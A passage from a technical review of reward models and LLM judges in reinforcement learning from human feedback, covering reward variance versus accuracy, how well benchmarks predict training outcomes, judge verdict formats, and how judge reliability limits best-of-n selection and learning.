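Without the division, the size of the gaps affects the speed of training. A simplified update shows how. Suppose one step multiplies each response's probability by 1 + η × (reward − average reward), where η is a small step size. The probabilities still add up to 1, and the average true quality of the policy's responses to that prompt changes by:

change in quality = η × correlation × (standard deviation of reward) × (standard deviation of quality)

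The sign of the correlation between reward and true quality, across the policy's own responses to the prompt, determines whether quality rises or falls. If the correlation is 0.27, as in Landesberg's main test, and both standard deviations are 1, a step with η = 0.1 raises quality by 0.027. Dividing all the rewards by 1,000 leaves their order and the correlation unchanged, but it also divides the gain by 1,000.

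Razin and colleagues separate these two properties of a reward model:

- Accuracy is the share of response pairs that the reward model puts in the same order as the true reward.
- Reward variance is the variance of the rewards across responses that the current policy gives to one prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between the rewards of two such responses.

Accuracy does not depend on how large the gaps between rewards are. Reward variance does, but it does not measure whether those gaps favour the better response. The variance also depends on the policy, because responses that the policy is unlikely to write contribute little to it.

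Their main theorem concerns the usual objective in RLHF, which is the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. It gives a minimum for the training time needed to raise the average reward by a chosen amount:

time ≥ C × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The average is over the training prompts, with responses from the initial policy. C depends on the chosen improvement, the strength of the penalty, the maximum response length and how sensitive the model's outputs are to its parameters. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum training time is ten times longer. The same limit applies to the true reward, because a policy that barely changes can't get much better by any measure. High variance only lowers the minimum time, so it doesn't guarantee fast training.

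The proof starts from the gradient, the direction and size of the change that most quickly raises the objective. Each response contributes to it in proportion to its probability and to the difference between its reward and the average. If all the likely responses have nearly the same reward, the gradient is close to zero. Training could still speed up if the gradient grew quickly, but Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives, which control how fast the gradient changes, are also small. The policy's parameters therefore stay near their starting values for a long time.

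### An accurate reward can train slowly

A second theorem compares two reward models. One orders every pair of responses correctly but gives them all nearly the same reward. The other gives a high reward to one good response and low rewards to all the rest, which it puts in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible responses, the second model orders at most 0.2% of pairs correctly. Training on it still raises the true reward in a time roughly inversely proportional to the initial probability of the good response, while training on the perfectly accurate model can take arbitrarily long.

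This proves only that such reward models exist. Razin and colleagues also show that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a model quickly and others slowly. They add that accurate reward models are usually safer over a long training run, since maximising an inaccurate reward can eventually lower true quality.

A third theorem shows that the best reward model can depend on the policy. Suppose a prompt has two excellent responses, and one reward model gives a high reward only to the first, while another gives a high reward only to the second. A policy that often writes the first response will learn quickly from the first model. It will learn slowly from the second, which gives almost everything the policy writes the same low reward. The reverse is true for a policy that often writes the second response.

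### The experiments with trained reward models

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on prompts from a dataset called UltraFeedback. Another reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for human preferences and defined the true reward. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, changing the share of prompts for which the training pairs came from the policy itself. They made a sixth by taking ArmoRM's own rewards and multiplying them by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which preserves the order of the responses. After normalising each model's rewards to a common overall scale, they measured the following:

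| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 66% | 73% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 62% | 75% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (the true reward) | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The policy was trained with RLOO three times on each reward. The shrunken version of ArmoRM raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the trained reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. In longer runs with such models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

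After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the training reward and at 0.83 with the gain in the true reward. Accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated at −0.28 with the gain in the true reward. These figures come from only six reward models, one of which was built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation doesn't mean accuracy is harmful.

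The correlation between reward variance and the true gain was much weaker in three further versions of the experiment, which all used the smaller Pythia-1B.

| Experiment | Variance and gain in the reward used | Variance and true gain | Average of variance and accuracy, and true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
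| Pythia-1B, initially fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

In the last row, the five trained reward models had similar variances, so variance could explain less of the differences in their results. The experiments support the claim that variance affects how fast a policy increases the reward it trains on, but they give weaker support for using variance alone to predict real improvement.

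Razin and colleagues also used four publicly available reward models to train six policies with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The least accurate reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest reward variance for all six policies. When it was used to train a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, it produced the largest gain in its own reward, 0.90, but the smallest gain in the true reward, 0.27. RM-Tulu-V2-8B produced the largest gain in the true reward, 0.32, and a gain of 0.74 in its own reward.

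Each of the three 1-billion-parameter policies had a different best reward model, as the third theorem allows. But for one of them, the top two were too close to separate (gains of 0.176 and 0.173), and the same reward model was best for all three larger policies. Reward variance and accuracy didn't fully explain the results. On Pythia-1B, two reward models were equally accurate on the policy's responses, at 70%, but the one with the lower variance produced the larger true gain.

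### What the theory assumes

The theorems assume exact gradients and infinitely small training steps, whereas real training estimates each gradient from a few sampled responses. The main theorem covers ordinary language models. The other two assume a tabular policy, which has a separate parameter for every possible response to every prompt and so can't generalise from one prompt to another.

The theorems also leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In the simplified update above, that division cancels the reward's standard deviation, so shrinking every reward for a prompt by the same factor would no longer slow training. Training with the shrunken version of ArmoRM was slow under RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO would probably have undone most of the shrinking. Razin and colleagues repeated some of the tests with public reward models using GRPO, but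 not this one. Low variance is still a problem for GRPO if the rewards are exactly tied or the gaps between them are small compared with the noise.

Reward variance can also come from the evaluator's errors. In the invented example used earlier for generalizability theory, only a third of the variance in scores for one policy's responses to a prompt reflected real differences. A noisier judge would produce higher variance but be a worse reward. For this reason, Razin and colleagues warn against simply multiplying all rewards by a large number, which enlarges the noise in the estimated gradient along with the signal.

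*ReDit* (2025) nevertheless raises the variance by adding random noise to each reward, and justifies this partly by the theorem. Training on mathematics problems became steadier with the noise. But the theorem gives only a minimum training time, and lowering that minimum doesn't prove that training gets faster. Noise unrelated to the response also leaves the average reward gap between good and bad responses unchanged, so any benefit must come from something other than better information about quality.

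*MMR1* gives a result in the opposite direction, a guaranteed minimum improvement per step that grows in proportion to a prompt's reward variance, and uses this result to choose training prompts. The guarantee applies to the reward the policy trains on, so it carries over to true quality only if that reward is accurate.

### Probable responses count for more

High variance at the start can also disappear during training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), from the same Princeton group, explain how in a follow-up paper, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. In their simplest setting, the push on a response equals its probability times its advantage, so a common mediocre response can get a stronger push than a rare excellent one.

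Suppose a policy writes a mediocre response (true reward 0.8) half the time, an excellent one (reward 1) 1% of the time and bad ones (reward −1) otherwise. The average reward is −0.08. The push on a response is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds this average. That gives 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44 for the mediocre response and 0.01 × 1.08 = 0.011 for the excellent one, which is about 40 times weaker. The policy soon writes the mediocre response nearly every time, so the reward variance is close to zero and progress towards the excellent response almost stops. Shang and colleagues prove that this slowdown can last arbitrarily long if the excellent response is rare enough at the start.

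An evaluator that wrongly gave the mediocre response −1 would avoid the delay, because only the excellent response would then have a positive advantage. This error would lower the initial reward variance from 0.81 to 0.04, yet the policy would reach the excellent response sooner. Initial variance therefore doesn't fully predict training speed, and some evaluator errors speed up training. Others do little harm, such as a wrong score for a response that the policy almost never produces.

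The same effect can make partial credit harmful. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow pairs of instructions, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave one point only for following both. When the policy initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, it sometimes learned only the easier one with partial credit but learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. In other cases partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so a developer has to check what the policy already does before choosing between them.

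## Do evaluators that score higher on benchmarks train better models?

Very inaccurate evaluators train bad models, but among reasonably good ones, a higher benchmark score has been a weak and sometimes misleading predictor of training results. Benchmark scores predict best-of-n results much better.

Researchers study this by scoring several evaluators on a benchmark, optimising a copy of the same model against each one, and comparing the resulting models. Each evaluator needs its own training run and gives only one data point, so these studies usually train with fewer than 20 evaluators.

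### Early studies

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, built ten reward models from Llama 3 8B by reversing different shares of the labels in the training data. They treated each one in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how often the substitute picked the truly better response on RewardBench, an older benchmark of response pairs. They then optimised a model against the substitute and calculated:

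share of gain = (gain in true reward from optimising the substitute) / (gain from optimising the true reward itself)

The substitute's accuracy had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.75 with this share for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO is an older alternative to GRPO that estimates a response's expected reward with a separate model instead of a group average. Substitutes with nearly the same accuracy often produced quite different results.

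If a substitute were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, its accuracy would fully determine how much of an increase in its score was real. The real share would be the variance of the true reward divided by the total variance, which is the generalizability coefficient again. An accuracy of 80% would mean that about 65% of any increase was real. But in the experiment, under strong optimisation, the true reward held steady for some pairs and fell for others with similar accuracy, so the errors can't all have been independent noise.

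Wen and colleagues also looked for test sets that predict training results better. For PPO, the most informative pairs contrasted a very good response with a middling one, while for best-of-n they contrasted a middling response with a poor one. This is likely because PPO changes the policy more, so the policy eventually writes mostly good responses and the reward model has to tell those apart. Testing five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for PPO slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67.

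Testing the reward models on the policy's own responses gave no consistent improvement. The earlier advice to test a judge on the kind of candidates it will face still holds, because Wen and colleagues only tried to identify the best of ten reward models, which can be done using easy pairs.

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reported that moderately accurate reward models trained better language models than the most accurate ones did. The researchers trained three sizes of T5, an older family of small language models, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. The researchers stopped training these reward models at different points to get a range of accuracies, from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. They suggest that the most accurate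 reward models caused overfitting.

There is only weak evidence that moderately accurate reward models train better models than the most accurate ones do. The trained models were graded by three other reward models with accuracies of only 70%, 78% and 71%, hardly better than the best of the reward models under test. A trained model could therefore get a high grade for answers that the graders wrongly prefer. Many of the reward models under test were moderately accurate, but only one per task was the most accurate, so if the results are noisy, a moderately accurate one will often come out best by chance. Reward variance doesn't explain the pattern, since the reward models that trained the best models gave more varied scores than the most accurate ones for relevance but less varied scores for factuality.

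In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) ran full RLHF training with different reward models and had people compare the resulting language models on a crowdsourcing platform. They then checked which of 12 metrics, measured in 12 domains, best predicted the human preferences. The resulting benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), contains 16,038 human preferences from Chatbot Arena and 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, each with 32 sampled responses (Frick, Li and colleagues, *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*).

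LMArena's post on the benchmark suggests that accuracy on individual pairs may be the better metric for choosing a training reward, while the Spearman correlation between model rankings may be better for choosing a leaderboard evaluator. Generalizability theory draws the same distinction between uses.

### RewardBench 2 and best-of-16

RewardBench 2, from Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. In the first five, a reward model must score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing would score 25%. The ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Every right answer should score above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones.

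Malik and colleagues tested whether the benchmark predicts best-of-n results. They used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model fine-tuned on example answers, to generate 16 responses to each prompt in seven other test sets covering mathematics, coding, factual questions, reasoning, instruction following and chat. Each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest for each prompt. Across the 113 models, the correlation between average benchmark score and the average score of the selected responses on the test sets was 0.87.

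That correlation compares averages across reward models, much as a leaderboard compares averages across language models. It shows that a reward model with a higher benchmark score will probably select better responses than one with a lower score, but not how well either selects. Suppose three reward models score 60, 70 and 80 on a benchmark and recover 5%, 10% and 15% of the available improvement. The correlation is a perfect 1, but even the best model misses 85% of the improvement.

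Two features of the test also made a high correlation easier to get. The 113 reward models varied widely in quality, which made them easier to rank, and the researchers chose a fairly weak model to write the responses. They had tried stronger models, but more of the 16 responses were then correct, so the choice between them mattered less. With the stronger models, results on the different test sets no longer correlated with each other. The 0.87 correlation may therefore not hold for a developer whose model already answers most prompts well.

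### Seventeen reward models in training

Malik and colleagues also trained the same Tulu model with PPO against 17 reward models. Before this training, the Tulu model averaged 54.1 on nine test tasks. The table groups the reward models by how closely their origins matched the Tulu model's.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, familiar prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
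| Built on Tulu, familiar prompts, deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, unfamiliar prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

"Familiar prompts" means the reward model's training data included prompts from the same collection as the PPO prompts. The deliberately poor reward models learned from data with reversed preferences. The worst scored 6.1 on the benchmark, far below chance, so it usually preferred wrong answers. Training against it lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0.

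The nine decent, well-matched reward models produced nearly the same result after PPO, although their benchmark scores differed by up to 19 points. Among them, the benchmark score has a correlation of 0.72 with the best-of-16 result and −0.26 with the PPO result, but the PPO results differ so little that the negative correlation is probably noise. All nine PPO results are close to 60.3, the score of a Tulu model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a reward model. The policy may have reached the limit of what it could learn from these data.

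The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored highest on the benchmark and in best-of-16 sampling, but they were much worse for training. The highest-scoring one raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model and differ only in their later training, so even a modest difference in origin was enough to make the reward models worse for training.

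The benchmark's correlation with PPO results depends on which reward models are compared. It is 0.72 across all 17, but −0.72 without the three deliberately poor ones. For the same 14, the correlation with best-of-16 results is still 0.66. The PPO correlation is negative because the mismatched reward models in this set happened to score highly, not because a high score does harm. But a developer choosing from a public ranking faces a similar mixture of well-matched and mismatched reward models.

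In the best-of-16 test, the Llama-based reward models chose well among responses from the same Tulu model that PPO started from. Their poor training results therefore probably don't come from a general inability to judge the initial policy's responses. The reward models may have misjudged the responses that the policy began to write as it changed. The problem could also lie in the PPO prompts, which differed from the test prompts, or in the size of the rewards relative to PPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model. The gap remained when the researchers tried a smaller penalty, but they did not isolate the cause.

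Scores on other benchmarks would not have predicted this problem. On PPE's human preferences, the nine good reward models scored between 59.5 and 63.5, and the three Llama-based ones were at the top with 63.2 to 63.5. One of the deliberately poor reward models scored 62.2. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the reward model.

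### Benchmarks built for one task

A benchmark may predict training results better if it tests what the training is meant to improve. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark that tests reward models on cultural knowledge, values, safety and language across ten cultures. They trained the same Tulu 3 8B SFT model with GRPO using each of 17 reward models, then tested the trained models on other sets of culture-specific questions. Scores on their benchmark explained more than 60% of the variance in the trained models' results. Scores on a translated version of RewardBench, which tests general ability, explained less than 10%.

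This is the clearest evidence that evaluators with higher benchmark scores train better models. The relationship held even though the 17 reward models came from several base models. But part of it may be due to GPT-4o, which helped prepare and check the benchmark and also graded the trained models' open-ended answers.

A high score on a specialised benchmark does not guarantee that a reward model will work well in use. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise responses that suit a particular user. The researchers compared six reward models' benchmark scores with their performance in use, with a policy of only half a billion parameters. The Spearman correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. The correlations for two earlier benchmarks were lower, at 0.03 to 0.14, and the researchers call their own benchmark a faithful predictor.

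With six reward models, though, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Ma and colleagues report narrow confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy, based on about a thousand response pairs in each domain, but these intervals don't show whether the relationship would hold for another six reward models.

### Verdict format, critique order and batching

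Benchmarks usually compare different evaluators, but in the medical and scientific training runs described earlier, Zhang and colleagues kept the judge the same and changed the format of its verdicts. They trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, with two judges, Qwen2.5-3B and the stronger GPT-OSS-20B. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the trained models on two test sets in each field. Each change of format therefore has 16 comparisons, but only eight are fully separate because each pair of test sets uses the same trained model.

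The researchers also measured the judges' accuracy directly. They collected responses from training and had three stronger models decide whether each response met each criterion. They treated the majority verdict as the correct answer.

The first change replaced true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 on each criterion. Models trained with ratings were better in ten of the 16 comparisons. With GPT-OSS-20B as judge, they were better in seven of eight, even though that judge's measured accuracy was lower with ratings in all four of its settings. With the small judge, they were better in only three of eight.

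Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage to fewer reward ties. Ratings reduced the share of tied response pairs in all eight combinations of policy, judge and field. They were also more consistent when the same judge scored a response again. A judge can be less accurate on average but more useful as a reward because it distinguishes responses that a true-or-false judge would score the same.

The lower measured accuracy of ratings doesn't prove that they contain less information, because accuracy is defined differently for the two formats. For true-or-false verdicts, it is the share that match the majority. For ratings, it is one minus the average distance from the stronger models' mean rating, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the stronger models all give a criterion 10, a judge that gives it 8 loses 0.2, while a true-or-false judge that marks it as met loses nothing. The gains from using ratings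 were also small. With GPT-OSS-20B, ratings raised the trained models' scores by an average of 0.011, and most scores were between 0.16 and 0.59.

A judge usually writes a critique of the response and then gives its verdict. Putting the verdict first gave the best or joint-best trained model in 12 of 16 comparisons and the highest accuracy in 5 of 8 settings, so here higher accuracy mostly went with better trained models. The change helped the small judge most, possibly because a weak judge's critique often contains mistakes that then lead it to the wrong verdict.

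A higher tie rate did not always lead to worse models. In medicine, the small judge tied more often when it gave the verdict first, but it also trained better models that way. The table shows two larger changes in tie rates for the Qwen3-1.7B policy. In a uniform group, all eight rewards are equal.

| Judge and field | Format | Tied pairs | Uniform groups | Trained model's scores on the two test sets |
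|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, science | One criterion per call | 26% | 3% | 0.558 and 0.516 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, science | All criteria in one call | 64% | 34% | 0.547 and 0.494 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medicine | Critique, then verdict | 35% | 6% | 0.261 and 0.321 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medicine | Verdict only | 69% | 39% | 0.262 and 0.323 |

In science, judging all the criteria in one call more than doubled the ties, and the trained model got worse. In medicine, dropping the critique doubled the ties but didn't change the trained model's result. The tie rates come from the first 80 steps of one run per setting, so they may not represent all the training that produced the scores. Still, they suggest that a reward can lose many distinctions without harming the trained model if those distinctions were mostly noise.

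Judging all the criteria together takes fewer calls, but it lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and produced the better model in only six of 16 training comparisons. It also made the small judge more lenient, especially towards criteria in the first part of the list. Leniency would cancel out in GRPO if it raised every response's reward equally, but a judge that accepts nearly everything also removes the differences between responses' rewards, which fits the sharp rise in ties.

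These experiments compare one trained model with another, so they show which format trained the better model but not how much the training helped. In a smaller test with a 7-billion-parameter policy, ratings won three of four comparisons and batching two of four.

### Choosing among revisions of a table

Kim's experiment on converting images of tables into web markup avoids the problem of one model grading another. A fixed formula, TEDS, compares each result with the known correct markup. It treats both tables as trees and bases the score on how many edits are needed to turn one into the other, with 1 for a perfect match.

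Kim had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite produce a first version of 476 tables from company reports (FinTabNet) and 272 from varied documents (OmniDocBench). The same model, acting as judge, then scored each version from 0 to 100 and listed its errors without seeing the correct answer. The generator used this feedback to revise the table. Seven rounds gave eight versions of each table. The results table shows how different ways of choosing a final version changed the average TEDS score compared with keeping the first.

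| Version kept | FinTabNet | OmniDocBench |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 |
| Last | −0.020 | +0.002 |
| Random | −0.014 | +0.003 |
| Highest judge score, random choice if tied | −0.014 | +0.006 |
| Highest judge score, earliest if tied | −0.006 | +0.007 |
| Truly best | +0.019 | +0.026 |

Better versions existed, but the judge rarely found them. Kim measures recovery relative to the first version, while Landesberg's tests measure it relative to random choice. Relative to random choice, and with ties broken at random, the judge's recovery was about 2% on FinTabNet and 13% on OmniDocBench. Choosing the earliest version in a tie looks better on FinTabNet mainly because the revisions tended to get worse, so favouring early versions helps even if the scores contain no information.

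The judge gave equal scores to 49% of pairs of different versions on FinTabNet and 38% on OmniDocBench. Ties were not the main problem, since some GPT and Claude judges tied on as few as 6% of pairs and their rankings still had almost no correlation with TEDS, or a negative one. Comparing versions in pairs also did no better than random choice. In repeated scoring, the main judge gave the same score three times in a row in only 69% of cases, even at a temperature of 0.

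Some of the judge's apparent errors were differences of convention. In one example, the first version put a section label in an ordinary cell, as the dataset required. The judge flagged this as an error for hiding the table's hierarchy, and the generator turned the label into a full-width merged heading. A reader might have found the revised table equally good or better. Kim did not ask people to rate the tables, so the results show that the judges failed to improve the match with the dataset, but not whether they made the tables more useful.

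The judge's feedback did not cause most of the damage either. When Kim replaced it with a general instruction to improve the table, in a repeat on 99 tables, the average decline was the same. In a later test on all the FinTabNet tables, again without feedback, an instruction to preserve the table's structure reduced the share of severe losses from 3.6% to 0.8%. The experiment therefore combines a failure of the generator, which spoiled correct tables when told to improve them, with a failure of the judge, which did not reject the spoiled versions.

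Replacing the current version only when a revision's judge score was at least 20 points higher raised the score on OmniDocBench by 0.012, or 45% of the possible gain over the first version. But Kim chose the 20-point margin after trying several, and on FinTabNet no margin improved on the first version.

### When judge rewards do improve models

Good models have also been trained using an LLM judge's verdicts. In Malik and colleagues' PPO experiment, most of the nine good reward models were trained entirely on about 270,000 comparisons by a GPT-4o judge, and the others were trained partly on them. Training against these reward models raised the policy's score from 54.1 to about 60. With so many comparisons, some of the judge's random mistakes probably averaged out.

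Selection by a judge can also work. Zhang and colleagues had judges choose among several complete answers to medical and scientific questions. The chosen answer scored higher on average than a single answer in all 32 combinations of policy, judge, field and number of candidates. The average gain was 7.8 points out of 100 with four candidates and 17.2 with 40. These judges had a list of criteria written for each question, whereas Kim's judges had only the image and the candidate markup.

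The criteria probably explain much of the difference, because they give the judge a list of what a good answer to that question contains. They also make success easier to achieve, because the final grader used the same criteria. The gains show that the judges could find answers that met the criteria, but those answers could still have faults the criteria don't cover. Kim's test was harder because its measure was independent of the judge.

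Extra information helps only if the evaluator can use it. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports that PPO training with several existing reward models gave consistently better results without a reference answer in the prompt than with one, probably because these reward models had not learned to use a reference.

A judge's usefulness also depends on how much room the generator has to improve. Kim repeated the table experiment with five other generators on 100 tables each. The weakest generator had the most to gain. Its tables improved by about 0.09 over the revisions, and choosing by the judge's score beat random choice under every tie-breaking rule. A strong generator with little room for improvement lost about 0.06. A judge that is useful for a weak model can thus be useless for a strong one, whose versions differ in subtler ways. This pattern is tentative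 because it rests on only six generators, counting the original, but it agrees with Malik and colleagues' difficulty in testing reward models on strong models' responses.

Finally, the judge has to score the kind of output it is good at judging. Zhang and colleagues tried beam search, in which the judge scores unfinished answers and the policy continues only the most promising. On science questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.1 when it answered without a judge. With beam search and four candidate continuations per step, it scored 40.5 with one judge and 45.7 with the other. Even with 20 continuations, it stayed below 55.1 with both judges. Yet both had improved the results when choosing among the same policy's finished answers to the same questions (best-of-n). Judging how an unfinished answer will turn out is a different task, and the judges' best-of-n results did not predict their failure at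 it.

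## How reliable does a reward need to be?

A reward with random errors can be useful at any reliability above zero. Lower reliability reduces the improvement from best-of-n sampling and slows reinforcement learning, so the reliability a developer needs depends on how much loss or delay they will accept. Some models have learned almost as well with 20% or 30% of their rewards flipped as with correct rewards, but others have done much worse.

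### Where 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 come from

The usual thresholds for reliability coefficients come from the psychologist Jum Nunnally. In the 1978 edition of his textbook *Psychometric Theory*, he considered 0.7 enough for early research, when it is still unclear whether a measure is worth developing. He considered 0.8 enough for basic research and thought that effort to go far beyond it was often wasted. When an important decision about a person depends on their exact score, he set a minimum of 0.9 and considered 0.95 desirable.

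The lowest of these figures has since been used in research on LLM judges. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) had seven judges rate texts and images under four versions of their instructions: the original, and versions with typing errors, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. From these ratings they estimated the underlying quality of each text or image, then calculated what proportion of the variance in the estimates was real variation rather than uncertainty. Their threshold for this proportion was 0.7, the figure from Nunnally that Zhu criticised. They mention reward modelling as one use of judges, but the threshold isn't based on what an optimiser does with the scores.

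Calculating the harm from unreliability directly is more useful than applying Nunnally's thresholds. Best-of-n sampling resembles Nunnally's decisions about individuals, which would suggest a threshold of 0.9, while reinforcement learning is more like research because some of the random error averages out. But Nunnally's figures reflect the harm mistakes do when people take tests, and giving a user the second-best of four answers usually does far less harm than misplacing a child at school.

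### What random errors cost in best-of-n sampling

Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus an unrelated random error, and both follow normal distributions. Reliability is the variance of quality divided by the variance of the scores. The covariance between scores and quality is just the variance of quality, because the error is unrelated to it. The within-prompt correlation is therefore:

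correlation = quality variance / √(quality variance × score variance) = √reliability

Under these conditions and without ties, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation, as Landesberg shows, so:

recovery = correlation = √reliability

The correlation also determines how often the evaluator scores the better of two responses higher:

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsine(correlation)/π

If the gap in score and the gap in quality between two responses are normal variables, they can be drawn as arrows separated by an angle whose cosine is their correlation. The evaluator prefers the worse response when the gaps have opposite signs, and the chance of that is the angle divided by 180 degrees. With a correlation of 0.5, the angle is 60 degrees, so the evaluator is wrong a third of the time and right 67% of the time.

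| Reliability | Correlation | Recovery | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 32% | 60% |
| 0.33 | 0.58 | 58% | 70% |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 71% | 75% |
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 84% | 82% |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 89% | 85% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 95% | 90% |

Recovery is the square root of reliability, so it is always higher than reliability. The last improvements in reliability take many more judges and add little recovery. In the invented example used earlier for generalizability theory, one judge had a reliability of 0.33 and eight independent judges had 0.80, so going from one judge to eight raises recovery from 58% to 89%. Reaching a reliability of 0.90 would take 18 judges and raise recovery only to 95%.

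A developer can also compensate for an unreliable judge by sampling more responses. On average, the highest of four scores is 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 16 is 1.77. A judge with a reliability of 0.33 that chooses from 16 responses therefore achieves 0.58 × 1.77, or 1.02 standard deviations above the mean, nearly the same as perfect selection from four. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the resources needed to generate and judge 12 more responses, and on the judge's errors being random.

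Each judge's personal preferences have to count as error in the reliability used in these formulas. In the invented example, repeated calls to a single judge gave a reliability of 0.73, which would predict a recovery of 85% when the real figure is 58%.

### How well the formula fits real judges

For each of the five judges that Landesberg tested on 500 prompts, recovery was within six percentage points of the within-prompt correlation, close to what the formula predicts. The fit was much worse in the smaller tests on RewardBench 2 and HelpSteer2.

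Landesberg also gives approximate requirements for best-of-four selection on the main dataset. The table compares them with the formulas above. Landesberg's accuracy figures count a tie as half right.

| Target recovery | Correlation needed, Landesberg | Correlation needed, formula | Accuracy needed, Landesberg | Accuracy needed, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.17 | 0.25 | 54% | 58% |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.50 | 60% | 67% |
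| 75% | 0.76 | 0.75 | 69% | 77% |
| 90% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 76% | 86% |

Landesberg's required correlations are close to the formula's for high recovery targets, but they are lower for modest targets and probably too optimistic there. At the main test's correlation of 0.27, interpolating between Landesberg's values in the first two rows gives a recovery of about 35%, while the formula gives 27%. The actual recovery was 21%.

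Landesberg suggests that best-of-four selection becomes useful in practice at a correlation of about 0.4. Recovery rises steadily with correlation and doesn't jump at 0.4, so this threshold is a judgement about when selection is worth the extra compute. A developer who can sample answers with little compute might accept a lower correlation.

Coarse scores lower recovery further. In another of Landesberg's calculations, with noise held fixed, recovery was 58% with continuous scores, 55% with 20 possible scores, 51% with ten and 41% with five. A 20-level scale is therefore fine-grained enough if the judge spreads its scores across it, but the judge in the main test did not.

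### False positives, false negatives and J

A verifier that gives only 1 or 0 can make a false positive, which rewards a wrong response, or a false negative, which rejects a correct one. On average, a correct response earns 1 minus the false-negative rate, and a wrong response earns the false-positive rate. The difference is:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

J is known in statistics as Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong responses equally often. It is negative if the verifier accepts wrong responses more often than right ones.

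A perfect verifier would give a gap of 1, so random errors shrink the expected training signal to J times its full size. If the verifier rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 10% of incorrect ones, J is 0.8. If both error rates are 30%, J is 0.4. At 50%, J is 0 and the rewards contain no information about correctness.

J can be very different from accuracy. If 80% of a policy's responses are correct, a verifier that accepts everything is 80% accurate, but its J is 0 and the policy can learn nothing from it.

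The random variation in the rewards does not shrink when the signal does. Suppose half the responses are correct and the verifier flips right and wrong verdicts equally often. Half the rewards are then 1 at any flip rate, so their variance is always 0.25. The random error in an average over N responses falls in proportion to 1/√N, so keeping the same ratio of signal to error requires N to grow in proportion to 1/J².

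Under the same conditions, the covariance between reward and correctness is 0.25J. Both standard deviations are 0.5, so dividing the covariance by their product gives a correlation of J and a reliability of J².

| Flip rate | J | Reliability | Steps needed with the same step size | Responses needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
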